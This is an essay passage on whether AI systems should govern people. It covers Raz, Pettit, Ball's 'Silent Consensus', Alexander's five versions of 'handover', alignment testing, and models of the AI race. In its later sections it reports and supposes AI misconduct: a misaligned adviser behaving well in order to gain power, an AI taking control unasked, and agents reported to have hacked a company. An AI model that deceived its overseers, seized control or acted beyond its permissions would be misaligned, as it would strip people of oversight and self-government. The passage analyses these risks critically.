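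The philosopher John Danaher adapted Estlund's discussion to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). An algocracy is a system in which algorithms collect information and make, or largely shape, the decisions that govern people. Danaher warns that such a system could produce better results than any human process and still lack legitimacy, because citizens could neither take part in its reasoning nor follow it. If residents could check a budget but not understand it, as with Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, they could argue only about whether to obey it.

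Danaher considered two responses. Societies could keep algorithms out of public decisions, but they would then lose whatever the algorithms do better. Or they could accept algorithms and either have people review the decisions or improve people's own abilities, but he doubted that either measure would keep up with the algorithms. He concluded that neither response was likely to work without sacrificing other things we value.

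Neither Estlund nor Danaher gives voters a reason never to delegate. In 1997, the British government gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates. Ministers still choose the inflation target, and Parliament can take the power back. A city could delegate decisions to its AI on similar terms, and the AI's authority would then come from the voters.

### When obedience serves your own reasons

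*The Morality of Freedom* also sets out Raz's influential account of authority, the *service conception*, which holds that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. Under his "normal justification thesis", someone normally has authority over a person if that person would comply better with the reasons she already has by following the other's directives than by trying to follow those reasons herself.

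Ana, for instance, already has reasons to make her savings last until she is 95. If she would do this better by following a pension adviser's instructions than by working it out alone, those instructions bind her in that area. Raz adds that the instructions should be based on Ana's reasons, not the adviser's, and that they replace her own weighing of those reasons. Similarly, two neighbours who take a dispute over a fence to an arbitrator can't treat his ruling as one more consideration and start arguing again, or going to him would have been pointless.

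An aligned AI bases its directives on people's own reasons. If it weighs those reasons more reliably than people do, they comply with them better by obeying it, which on Raz's account gives it authority over them. Raz also lets authority vary from person to person. He suggests that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, because she has nothing to gain by deferring. Ana might once have claimed that exemption against a health ministry, but she couldn't claim it against an AI that knew more pharmacology than she did.

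Raz limited the thesis with the *independence condition*, set out in a 2006 article. Authority extends only to matters on which it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself. It makes sense to take an antibiotic on someone else's instructions, because all that matters is getting the dose right. Ana would also be foolish to ignore an AI that could predict with great accuracy which of two men would make her happier. But she would have no duty to marry the man it picked, because part of the value of the marriage lies in her having chosen it.

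This holds however good the machine becomes, because the condition concerns the kind of decision, not who is good at making it. It protects much of private life, but how far it applies to politics is less clear. Setting a bus timetable seems like the antibiotic decision. Deciding what the bus service is for is arguably more like the marriage decision, because a community that chooses its own purposes is leading its own life. But Ana has one vote among hundreds of thousands, and when she is outvoted, the decision is the city's and not hers. The independence condition therefore covers public aims only if having a share in a collective decision is valuable to her even when she doesn't get her way, and philosophers disagree about whether it is.

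Another limit applies even when getting the right answer is all that matters. *Authority and Expertise*, a paper on Estlund and political experts, argues that the point of obeying an expert is to make up for one's own unreliability, so obedience is justified only if it doesn't bring back very similar problems. Someone who is bad at judging pension plans may be just as bad at judging which of five AI advisers to obey, or at noticing when one of them is advising on something it doesn't know about. She would soon see from the results if an adviser had chosen the wrong dose of medicine, but if it had chosen the wrong plan for the next fifty years, she would find out too late to change her mind.

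### A kind master is still a master

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) revives an old Roman idea of freedom. Pettit thinks a slave is plainly not free even if a fond master lets him do whatever he likes, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. So for Pettit, freedom requires more than nobody interfering with you. He calls it *domination* when someone has the power to interfere in your choices and you have no control over that power.

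The argument is that anyone subject to a power they can't control is unfree, however well the holder uses it. A governing AI that people could neither overrule nor remove would hold such a power, so people under it would be unfree even if all its decisions were excellent.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think Pettit exaggerates, because what matters is how likely interference is. A slave whose master would almost certainly never interfere has, in their view, lost very little freedom of action. This reply is stronger for machines than for slave owners. A kind master is frightening partly because he has moods and the slave must keep flattering him, while a stable, aligned AI would have no moods and need no flattery. But people would still have things by permission rather than by right. Most people would rather own their house than live there at a landlord's pleasure, even if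 they were just as sure of keeping it and the rent never rose.

Human governments dominate people too. A majority can dominate a minority as a master dominates a slave, so Pettit asks for courts, public justification and ways to contest decisions, as well as elections. His argument supports government that the governed can control. That would rule out a council that nobody could vote out, but it might allow an AI that residents could overrule or switch off.

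The objection to relying on someone else's goodwill also applies to whoever owns the AI. Anthropic consulted 1,000 people on its model's principles, but Obsolete complains that the company alone decided whether and how to use their answers. That complaint would hold even if Anthropic had accepted every suggestion, because the public would still have been relying on its goodwill.

In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, argues that machines could make domination more complete than it has been. He notes that political power has always rested on the cooperation of many people. Rulers needed soldiers to fight, clerks to administer and workers to pay taxes, and all of them could refuse. Even a slave society depended on its slaves for work. If autonomous weapons did the fighting and data centres produced the revenue, a government could do without these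 people's cooperation. People who contributed no labour, taxes or soldiers would have nothing to withhold, so they would have to rely entirely on formal rights, which whoever controlled the machines could ignore.

### Someone to answer for the result

A *responsibility gap* occurs when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in a 2004 article. We can fairly blame someone for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it. The makers and users of a machine that keeps learning can't fully predict or control what it does, so when it causes harm, there may be nobody to blame.

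Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender. The programmers couldn't have foreseen the attack, the commanding officer didn't control it, and punishing the aircraft would be meaningless. Sparrow thought that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded sending such a weapon into battle would be unethical.

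A more reliable machine would do less harm than people, but nobody would answer for the harm it still did. That is a reason to let people decide, but saving enough lives can outweigh it. Suppose that doctors deciding who gets an intensive-care bed make errors that kill 100 patients a year, and that an AI's errors would kill 20. It would be hard to tell the families of the 80 patients the AI would have saved that having someone to blame mattered more.

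Danaher goes further, arguing in an article published online in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are welcome. If two patients have equal claims to the last ventilator, the doctor who chooses will let one of them down and may feel guilty for years despite having done nothing wrong. Handing the choice to a machine could spare the doctor that guilt. This seems right for the doctor but less so for the family of the patient who goes without, who may want a person to explain the decision and be sorry for it. It is a bad model for government, because officials often claim they had no choice, and voters could not hold a council accountable if it could blame the system for every unpopular decision.

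Owners can close part of the responsibility gap by agreeing in advance to pay for any harm their system does, even if they were not careless, although paying compensation is not the same as deserving blame. Proposals for meaningful human control go further, requiring that a system respond to human reasons and that its actions trace back to a person who understood it.

That last demand still depends on competence. If an official signs a decision whose reasoning she can't follow, it would be unfair to blame her for its flaws. Her signature provides less accountability as the machine's reasoning moves further beyond hers.

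### Standing and inheritance

Ball made his own case for human rule in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. He then adapted it as an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and for the website of his employer, OpenAI, where it is titled *The Silent Consensus* and carries a note that the views are his and not the company's. The title refers to a mostly unspoken belief, which he finds throughout the AI industry, that people are bound to lose their primacy.

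*Human primacy* means that people, collectively, remain the main deciders of where the world goes. Ball grants that nobody controls the world today, and that there is no "we" who decides what to do. But no other species seriously competes with people for control of resources, and he thinks this is worth preserving. He regards the claim that AI is a mere tool with no real understanding as denial, and refuses to use it to defend human primacy. He also worries that competition will push companies to remove people from management.

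His best argument is that a citizen doesn't lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement, so she shouldn't lose it when a machine with better judgement arrives.

We withhold the vote from children because of their judgement, but that doesn't justify putting adults under an AI guardian, even though a superintelligence might be further above Ana than she is above her daughter. Adults decide for children for a limited time, partly to raise people who can decide for themselves. Nobody proposes that people under an AI guardian would ever grow up. Besides, Ana's daughter can't vote because she hasn't reached a standard that we set for everyone, however clever her mother is. Ana has reached that standard, and she would still meet it if an AI were far cleverer than her.

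The argument leaves room for a great deal of AI, because it shows that Ana keeps her vote but not that her vote must govern everything. The blogger Scott Alexander has replied that government is a service, so people may keep their standing as customers while somebody else does the work. The disagreement is over whether an electorate is more like customers or owners.

Ball's argument from inheritance is weaker. He writes that people came "up out of the mud" and made morality, law and art, so civilisation belongs to them and they are its stewards. He admits that machines trained on almost the whole written record are in some sense heirs as well. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he answered in the lecture that machines may join the conversation of civilisation but must accept that it is a human one.

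It isn't clear why people must decide if an AI would decide better. A steward's first duty is to the thing in her care, so a family that inherits a damaged painting may have a duty to hire a restorer. Appeals to ancestry also have a poor history in politics, where people whose forebears built a country have often used that fact to keep newcomers from voting. The Salient complains that Ball values human activity merely for being human, without explaining what makes it good, and so can't tell a humane future from a bad one with people in charge. This is a fair criticism of the appeal to inheritance, but it has less force against the argument from standing, which is attractive because nobody has to prove their virtue to count.

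The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball accepted he might be wrong. He said that if autonomous companies begin to beat human ones, many basic tenets of liberalism may have to go. But if a citizen's standing doesn't depend on her competence, she can't lose it by losing to a better competitor. Her defeat would show only that people had lost the power to make their standing count, which would wrong them but wouldn't refute those tenets.

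### The dignity of the person

Catholic teaching reaches a similar conclusion without relying on human achievement. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of papal teaching, is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", according to the Vatican's notice *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of workers in the industrial age.

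The Vatican had argued from human dignity in earlier statements on AI. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, holds that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills, intellectual achievements or success, because it comes from being created in the image of God. In June 2024, Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries that taking away people's ability to decide about their own lives would condemn humanity to a future without hope. He said that human dignity depends on keeping proper human control over the choices AI programs make.

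The religious argument from dignity holds that every person has a worth that doesn't depend on ability, and that deciding about one's own life, and answering for it, is part of living as a being with that worth. On this view, no gain in efficiency or accuracy can justify taking those decisions away. Because the argument doesn't rest on ability, a more capable AI doesn't weaken it. A secular version based on Immanuel Kant is more vulnerable, because Kant based dignity on the capacity to reason and to set ends for oneself. An AI that truly had this capacity would have dignity too. People would keep their dignity, but it would no longer be a reason to prefer them to machines as rulers.

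The religious version is more secure in one respect but weaker in another, because atheists can reasonably reject its main premise. Estlund's example of a Pope with a line to God shows why a state couldn't use that premise to justify coercing them. Believers can still act on it, or vote with people who reach the same conclusion for other reasons.

Dignity is also a clearer reason to protect individuals than to protect self-government. The Church lived with kings for most of its history without concluding that their subjects had lost their dignity. The principle of *subsidiarity*, which Pius XI stated in 1931, applies more directly to politics. Under this principle, a larger body should not take over what people and smaller groups can do for themselves. If the parish or the town can do the job, it should keep it, even if a ministry or a machine could do it better. An AI that quietly took over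 every decision in Ana's city would violate subsidiarity even if all the decisions improved.

### Which arguments depend on human competence?

Of the arguments for letting people decide, only the one from self-knowledge depends on people being the best judges, and it fails when they aren't. Raz's normal justification thesis also depends on who judges better, so it supports letting the AI decide when the AI is the better judge.

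Estlund's defence of democracy, the demand for someone answerable, and subsidiarity require only that people be competent enough. For Estlund, they must decide better than chance; to be answerable, they must understand what they sign; and for subsidiarity, they must be able to run a town. A superior machine doesn't by itself make people less competent, but lack of practice could. A council that had approved the AI's budget unread for twenty years might no longer be able to write one.

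Pettit's argument about domination doesn't depend on competence, although people need some competence to control anything in practice. Raz's independence condition, the Catholic argument from dignity and Ball's claim about standing don't depend on it either. His appeal to inheritance also belongs here, but it is too weak to add much. These arguments would apply even to an AI that never made a mistake. None of them requires people to write the bus timetable or choose the dose of an antibiotic. They protect each person's control over her own life and, if Pettit and Ball are right, the public's power to set common aims and take back what it has delegated.

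That protection also allows worse decisions. If the adviser's budget would save 500 more lives a year than the council's, then 500 more people die each year that the council overrules it. Societies do accept some preventable deaths to protect rights. Compulsory kidney donation would save thousands of patients, but governments keep donation voluntary because a person's body is her own. Few people think such rights hold no matter how many die, though, and the arguments for human control that don't depend on competence leave open how much worse human decisions could get before people ought to give way.

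## What is the case for handing control to a well-aligned AI?

People who favour handing control to an AI believe that its decisions could one day be so much better than ours that we ought to defer to it. They agree with their critics that human interests come first, but they think an aligned AI might serve those interests better than any human government could. If it did, they think, people who cared about their own welfare would put it in charge.

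The best-known defence is Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover* (Astral Codex Ten, October 2026), which complains that critics confuse his view with *successionism*, the belief that AI should replace humanity even if that harms human interests. Some people do hold that belief. Teslo describes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, "The Silicon Man", which calls humans "an intermediary step" and suggests that building our successors may be our purpose. Teslo also overheard people in San Francisco say they would accept all humans disappearing if something better replaced them.

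Alexander calls successionism a concise description of what AI safety opposes. By his definition, a handover succeeds only if it leaves people better off. An AI that let humanity die out to make room for happier machines would have failed.

### The state as a service

Alexander thinks handing control to an AI sounds wrong to many people because they have a nationalist picture of government, in which the state is the highest expression of a people and its leader must be one of them. He prefers a liberal picture, in which the state is a service provider that helps individuals pursue their own goals by supplying such things as coordination, public order and redistribution. Presidents already call themselves public servants, and hardly anyone objects to robot servants. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, cities would use them, so he argues that we should also use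 robot legislators if they supplied order and coordination better than human ones.

This works well for part of what governments do. Residents of Ana's city agree that the bins should be empty, and anyone can check whether they are. But a legislature also decides which services the state should provide and who should pay for them, and no similar check can show whether it decided well. An AI legislature would have to get its aims from somewhere. Alexander describes five versions of handover, from weakest to strongest, which give people very different amounts of say over those aims.

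### Five versions, and what people keep in each

Under the weakest version, "Kemalist AI", people keep elections, parliaments and presidents, but AI soldiers guard the constitution. Alexander shares Dean Ball's worry that rulers will no longer need workers and soldiers to cooperate. He asks who would give orders to a robot army. If the president did, the president could stage a coup. If every order needed the agreement of the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, those few people could stage one together. Requiring 51% of voters to approve each order with a private digital key might work, but he doubts that anyone would adopt this rule. He concludes that the AI soldiers should be loyal to democracy and to no particular person. He sees this as a more final form of an old arrangement, since states already depend on soldiers who believe in democracy.

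The name refers to Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic, and to the army, which saw itself as the guardian of his principles. The precedent is unsettling because the army overthrew an elected government in 1960, and the new regime hanged the prime minister, Adnan Menderes, the following year. An army that protects democracy has to decide when democracy is in danger, and if it were made of robots, nobody could overrule it by force.

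"President Claude" goes further but keeps elections. Alexander imagines that a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president, and that in 2028 a perfectly aligned "Claude 10" runs against JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Claude 10 can't lie, has no wants of its own and consults people wiser than itself. Its policies are closer to yours than any other candidate's. He points out that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama in 2008 can't have cared much about having a president who looked like them. They wanted competence and good character, and by assumption Claude 10 has more of both.

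He also thinks continued human leadership is worse than we admit. Better politicians would have saved lives and lifted people out of poverty, and he expects fifty more years of the present decline to end in dictatorship, civil war or some kind of annihilation. This is a strong case for electing Claude 10 once, but an incumbent that could out-argue every rival might never lose a later election. Voters would find it hard to tell whether it kept winning because it governed well or because it campaigned well.

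In the "Parliament of Angels", every citizen would have an AI representative. Ana, for example, could train hers by writing essays about her politics, filling in a questionnaire, or naming her favourite pundit and listing her disagreements with them. It would then vote as she would if she were smarter, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's representatives. She could override it and vote directly whenever she liked.

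This version addresses a weakness of direct democracy. Alexander describes the sort of trick that interest groups try on California's voters, in which an "End Homelessness Act" gives one cent to ending homelessness and $10 billion to the group that wrote it. An AI would read the whole act. Ana would formally have more power than she has today. But if her representative voted to close the bus route to the clinic, on the grounds that a better-informed Ana would want that, she couldn't check whether this was true. She could override the vote only if she noticed it among thousands of others.

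Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the fourth version the "Night Watchman". In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. An AI in that role would leave people to run almost everything, but they would no longer make the final decisions about the use of force.

The fifth version is "God". In the passage Teslo quotes, Alexander says that if people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction "for itself and for humanity". They might tell it only to "please arrange the world as you see fit". People would then keep only the powers the AI chose to leave them. It might leave them many, including elections, if it concluded that people live better when they govern themselves. But they would hold those powers by its permission, which is what Pettit objects to.

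The words "for itself" also blur the distinction that Alexander drew at the start. If the AI's own direction ever conflicted with humanity's, a handover would depend on the AI putting humanity first, and nobody could make it do so.

### Handover for want of anything better

Others accept handover without liking it. The developer who told Teslo that he saw no other future after superintelligence added that handover was still much better than his greatest fear, that everyone dies.

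Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, explains this resignation. He has looked at the alternatives to handover and finds each either worse or too unstable to last long. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI at all. He thinks most AI companies realise that people don't want a handover, but have nothing better to offer and hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will think of something.

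The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers one alternative. As Zvi describes it, people would use aligned AIs to monitor other AIs and to stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones that none could endanger the world. But Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the present path. His approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

The pessimists may be right that no one has a stable plan for controlling a superintelligence. Their argument assumes that someone will build one, so it supports choosing a planned handover over an accidental one once that happens, but it doesn't justify building a superintelligence in the first place.

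Prominent advocates of handing control to an aligned AI seem to want a pause in AI development first. Teslo calls *AI 2040*, a proposal by well-known members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of a handover. According to Zvi, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, several of its plans involve working for a global pause. Alexander, who would happily hand the world to an aligned AI, groups these plans together as "Plan A" and considers it the best option. He also thinks it will probably fail, so he wants companies and researchers to prepare for a world without a pause, and he opposes tactics that would make such a world more dangerous.

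### Who holds the view?

People usually cite an informal estimate by Teslo. Parekh reports it as 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the big AI companies holding some version of handoverism, with a higher share among people in core roles inside the companies. Teslo based the estimate on conversations in San Francisco, where she had lived for three weeks when she published her essay. It combines people who would welcome a benevolent superintelligence with people who are resigned to one and might change their minds if they had a workable alternative. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats the figure as the share that "supports" handover, which makes it sound firmer than it is. He also says that the general public strongly dislikes the idea.

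Parekh notes that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Elon Musk feared in 2015 that people would end up as AI's pet Labradors, and by 2026 he seemed to have accepted the prospect. These AI builders are mostly making predictions, and someone can predict a handover without wanting one.

In November 2026 several leading figures publicly opposed handing control to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and that AI should give everyone more agency, TheWrap reports. But in the same post he found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. That doubt is the pessimists' main premise, though Wang rejects their conclusion. He believes a better future is possible if the whole industry leaves its "default path", but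 he says little about where it should go instead.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said that if curing cancer meant losing all control over the future, that was "a terrible sales pitch". Taken literally, his remark is about whether people would accept the trade. According to Zvi, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, also disavowed what Ball calls the silent consensus.

The fullest rejection came from Amodei, who compares government by AI to autocracy. Advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks the same reasoning applies "word for word" to government by AI. This objection would apply even to a selfless autocrat. Alexander therefore couldn't answer it by saying that autocrats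 are dangerous because they have appetites of their own, which an aligned AI would lack.

Amodei also distinguishes governing from doing tasks. In many cases, he is happy for AI to drive a car or design a cancer drug from start to finish, but he wants limits where this would eliminate too many jobs or let AI improve faster than people can control.

Not everyone believed Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reported it alongside two earlier remarks. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around, and in February 2026 he said people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend. Obsolete cites an Axios report about an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Williams thinks it is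 reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

On the other side, Zvi compared the denial with Amodei's public record and found it consistent. The 2024 remark is a forecast. The February remark fits the distinction between handing over tasks and handing over government, since driving a car is also safety-critical. The slide is harder to reconcile with the denial, but it is several years old and nobody has shown that Amodei wrote it. This evidence isn't enough to show that he secretly favours a handover.

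How Amodei would prevent a handover matters more than whether he opposes one. According to Obsolete, he suggested in February that representative governments might one day have a say in the principles Anthropic gives Claude, but not yet, because legislatures are too slow. In September he told CBS that some combination of democratic governments might oversee the company, which would take years to arrange. A company that expects superintelligence sooner than that could sincerely oppose a handover and still drift into one.

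### Can anyone check the AI first?

Alexander knows that most readers will want to reject his hypothetical and predict that Claude 10 will turn out to be a monster, and he asks why we should be so cynical. Kant wrote that nothing straight was ever made from the crooked timber of humanity, but people have built woodworking machines that can cut a right angle to within a fraction of a millimetre.

Carpenters can check a right angle with a set square, but there is no such instrument for character. Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish that an AI was benevolent. Developers can't yet count on even much simpler kinds of good behaviour. In the summer of 2026, according to The Straits Times, OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

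A long record of good behaviour would be weaker evidence of alignment than we might hope. Suppose the AI adviser in Ana's city has written excellent budgets for ten years and the council is thinking of putting it in charge. An aligned adviser would have that record, but so would a misaligned one that behaved well in order to be put in charge. The record would also come from a time when people could overrule the adviser, so it might not predict how the adviser would behave once they couldn't. The council might ask other AIs to examine the adviser, but then it would need a reason to trust them. Amodei gives the same warning about using AI for alignment research.

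One reply from supporters of handover is that voters also know very little about human candidates and elect them anyway. That is true, but a bad president leaves after four or eight years and needs the cooperation of thousands of officials while in office.

The other, better reply is that keeping people formally in charge does not remove the need to check the AI, because a misaligned superintelligence might take control without waiting for anyone to offer it. Anyone who builds such a system therefore needs a way to verify that it is aligned, whatever they think about handover. This is an effective answer to a company that condemns handover while racing towards superintelligence, but not to someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence until the verification problem is solved. It also doesn't make a handover any safer.

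### What is it worth to wait?

The difficulty of checking whether an AI is aligned matters because people might not be able to reverse a mistake. This is a risk even in the weaker versions of handover, where voters could in principle remove President Claude at the next election, because Alexander introduces President Claude in a country that already has AI soldiers. Soldiers loyal to democracy would enforce the election result, but if both they and the president were misaligned, nobody could make the president leave. The safety of having an AI president therefore depends on the AI soldiers already being loyal to democracy.

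An AI that wanted people to be able to correct it would also help. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. A president with that disposition would step down when asked. Someone would also have to verify whether the training had worked.

Alexander's strongest reply is that human rule may also lead to an irreversible outcome. Once AI can replace workers and soldiers, a human dictator could rule forever, so the defenders of freedom would have to stop every attempt to seize power. We therefore have to weigh the risks of waiting against the risk of handing over control too early.

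A made-up example shows how this comparison works. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that an AI is aligned. Let a good handover be worth 1, a bad one 0, and continued human rule 0.7. Handing over immediately is then worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

on average. This beats 0.7, so on these numbers a handover is better than never handing over at all.

But people could also test the AI first. Imagine a test that passes every aligned AI and catches 80% of misaligned ones. It costs 2% of all value, whatever the result, because some people die waiting for cures and the world runs other risks in the meantime. There is a 0.90 chance that the AI is aligned and passes, a 0.08 chance that it is misaligned and the test catches it, and a 0.02 chance that it is misaligned and slips through. If people keep control whenever the AI fails, testing is worth

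0.98 × (0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0) = 0.98 × 0.956 ≈ 0.937.

Testing first is better than handing over immediately, even though the AI was very probably aligned all along. The whole gain comes from the 8% of cases in which people learn that they should keep control, and they can act on what they learn only because they haven't yet given it away. The test stops being worthwhile when its cost *c* is large enough that

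(1 − *c*) × 0.956 = 0.90,

which gives a cost of about 5.9%. If each year of waiting lost 2% of all value, people could afford just under three years of testing.

The result depends on how many misaligned AIs the test catches. If they usually recognised the test and behaved well during it, so that it caught only 20% of them, testing would be worth about 0.896, slightly less than handing over at once. If running the test reduces the value of the outcome by 2%, it has to catch at least 26% of misaligned AIs to be worthwhile. A bad test also makes people overconfident, a harm this calculation leaves out.

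The value of the test also depends on what people have to fall back on. Those who are resigned to a handover don't believe that continued human rule is worth 0.7, because they expect it to collapse into catastrophe or dictatorship. If it were worth only 0.3, the largest loss worth accepting for the test would fall from 5.9% to 2.6%. So a large part of the disagreement about waiting is about how long people could safely stay in charge. A pause of the kind Alexander supports would make waiting less dangerous.

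A third assumption is that a good handover is worth 1. Someone persuaded by Raz or Pettit might value it at 0.75, because even a perfect ruler would take away something that matters. Immediate handover would then be worth 0.675, which is less than keeping human rule, even though the AI is still 90% likely to be aligned.

### Who agreed to this?

In the calculation above, a single decision-maker weighs the options for everybody. Teslo objects that she can't see how this takes into account the consent of most of humanity. Obsolete argues that a democratic process would have begun by asking whether to build the technology at all. "No one voted for this," it says of the attempt to replace people with machines.

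Supporters can answer that nobody voted for the existing order either. Ana, for example, was born into her country and never signed its constitution. They can also say that some versions of handover include consent, since President Claude has to win an election and the angels take instructions from the people they represent. These are fair points about the weaker versions. In the strongest version, people hand over control once they have determined "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned, and much depends on whether "our" means eight billion people or the staff of one company.

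A more ambitious answer is that the right kind of AI would take everyone's wishes into account. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, proposed that a superintelligence should follow humanity's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, objects that this leaves out humanity's actual consent (*Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, a debate recorded by Shapira). She thinks Yudkowsky's team meant to build the AI first and would never have asked for that consent. Shapira replies that the idea already includes consent, because the AI would do only what people would endorse.

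Elmore's argument is stronger. Estlund's doctor needs her patient's consent even when she knows which operation is right and is sure he would agree if he understood his scans. That he would agree is a reason to keep explaining, and it can replace his actual consent only when he can't answer. Most people can answer, so predicting that they would agree to AI control is not a substitute for asking them.

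People also can't consent to a handover that they don't know is happening. Zvi reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, wants governments to obtain reports on how much of the relevant work AI companies have already automated. Without these reports, the public might learn of a handover only after it was complete.

Suppose the world held an honest referendum and 60% voted for the godlike AI. An ordinary election binds the losers partly because they can try again in a few years, but they couldn't try again after this one. In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that a person can't validly sell himself into slavery, because it makes no sense to use one's freedom to give it up for good. Voting away everyone's control is harder to justify than selling oneself, since the voters would also be giving up other people's freedom. Ana's daughter would be too young to take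 part, and once she was old enough, she could vote only if the AI allowed it.

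## Does competition take the choice away?

The arguments for and against a handover assume that people will get to choose. Many people in the AI industry doubt this, because they expect anyone who holds back to lose to someone who doesn't.

Competition could take the choice away in two ways. *Racing* happens when the companies or states that build AI become less cautious because they fear a rival will get ahead. *Delegation* happens when the people who use AI hand decisions over to it to keep up with their competitors. For example, a bank might let software decide on loans because a rival bank already does and charges less. If every developer agreed to build nothing stronger, the race would end, but the bank would still have the same reason to let software make its loan decisions.

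### Why the leading team cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

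Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with roughly that probability, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the follower gets 1 − *e* when it does. The follower therefore overtakes if

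*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the follower past, so it sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Lowering the enmity to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.5 and cuts the chance of disaster to 50%, with no change in either team's skill. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

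Both teams may dislike where this leads. Suppose the lead is 0.1 and the enmity 0.3, so that the leader's safety is one third and the chance of disaster is 67%. If the leader could bind itself to complete safety, the follower would overtake it with a safety level just under 0.9, and the chance of disaster would drop to about 10%. The leader would lose the race but still be better off, with an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 instead of 0.33. But if nothing binds the leader, it will see the follower at 0.9 and cut its own safety slightly to get back in front. The follower will then do the same, and they will go on until the leader is back at one third. Competition takes the choice away from these teams because neither can make a promise that the other would believe.

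### More rivals and more information

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. Suppose each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. If the teams know one another's skill, the paper's formulas give an average chance of disaster of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. With more teams, the top two tend to be closer in skill, so the leader has less room for caution.

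Information about the teams' skill also adds to the danger. If no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Teams that know the race is close have a strong reason to cut safety, whereas a team that can't tell has less to gain from a small cut.

As an exception to the rule about extra teams, a larger field can be safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than the speed gained by skipping precautions. In that case, only weak teams skip precautions, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

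A newer model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports the main result. In it, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Splitting the same resources among more firms raises both total speed and the risk of doom. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

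Most of the danger in the 2013 model comes from the assumption that the first AI decides the contest. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that rivals might copy, steal or independently rediscover an advanced system, so several developers could have one within a short time. If coming second is still worth a lot, the loser has less to fear from a rival's success, which has the same effect in the model as lower enmity. The model also treats precautions only as delay, although careful testing can help a company sell its product. And because the contest happens only once, the teams can't punish a rival for skipping precautions.

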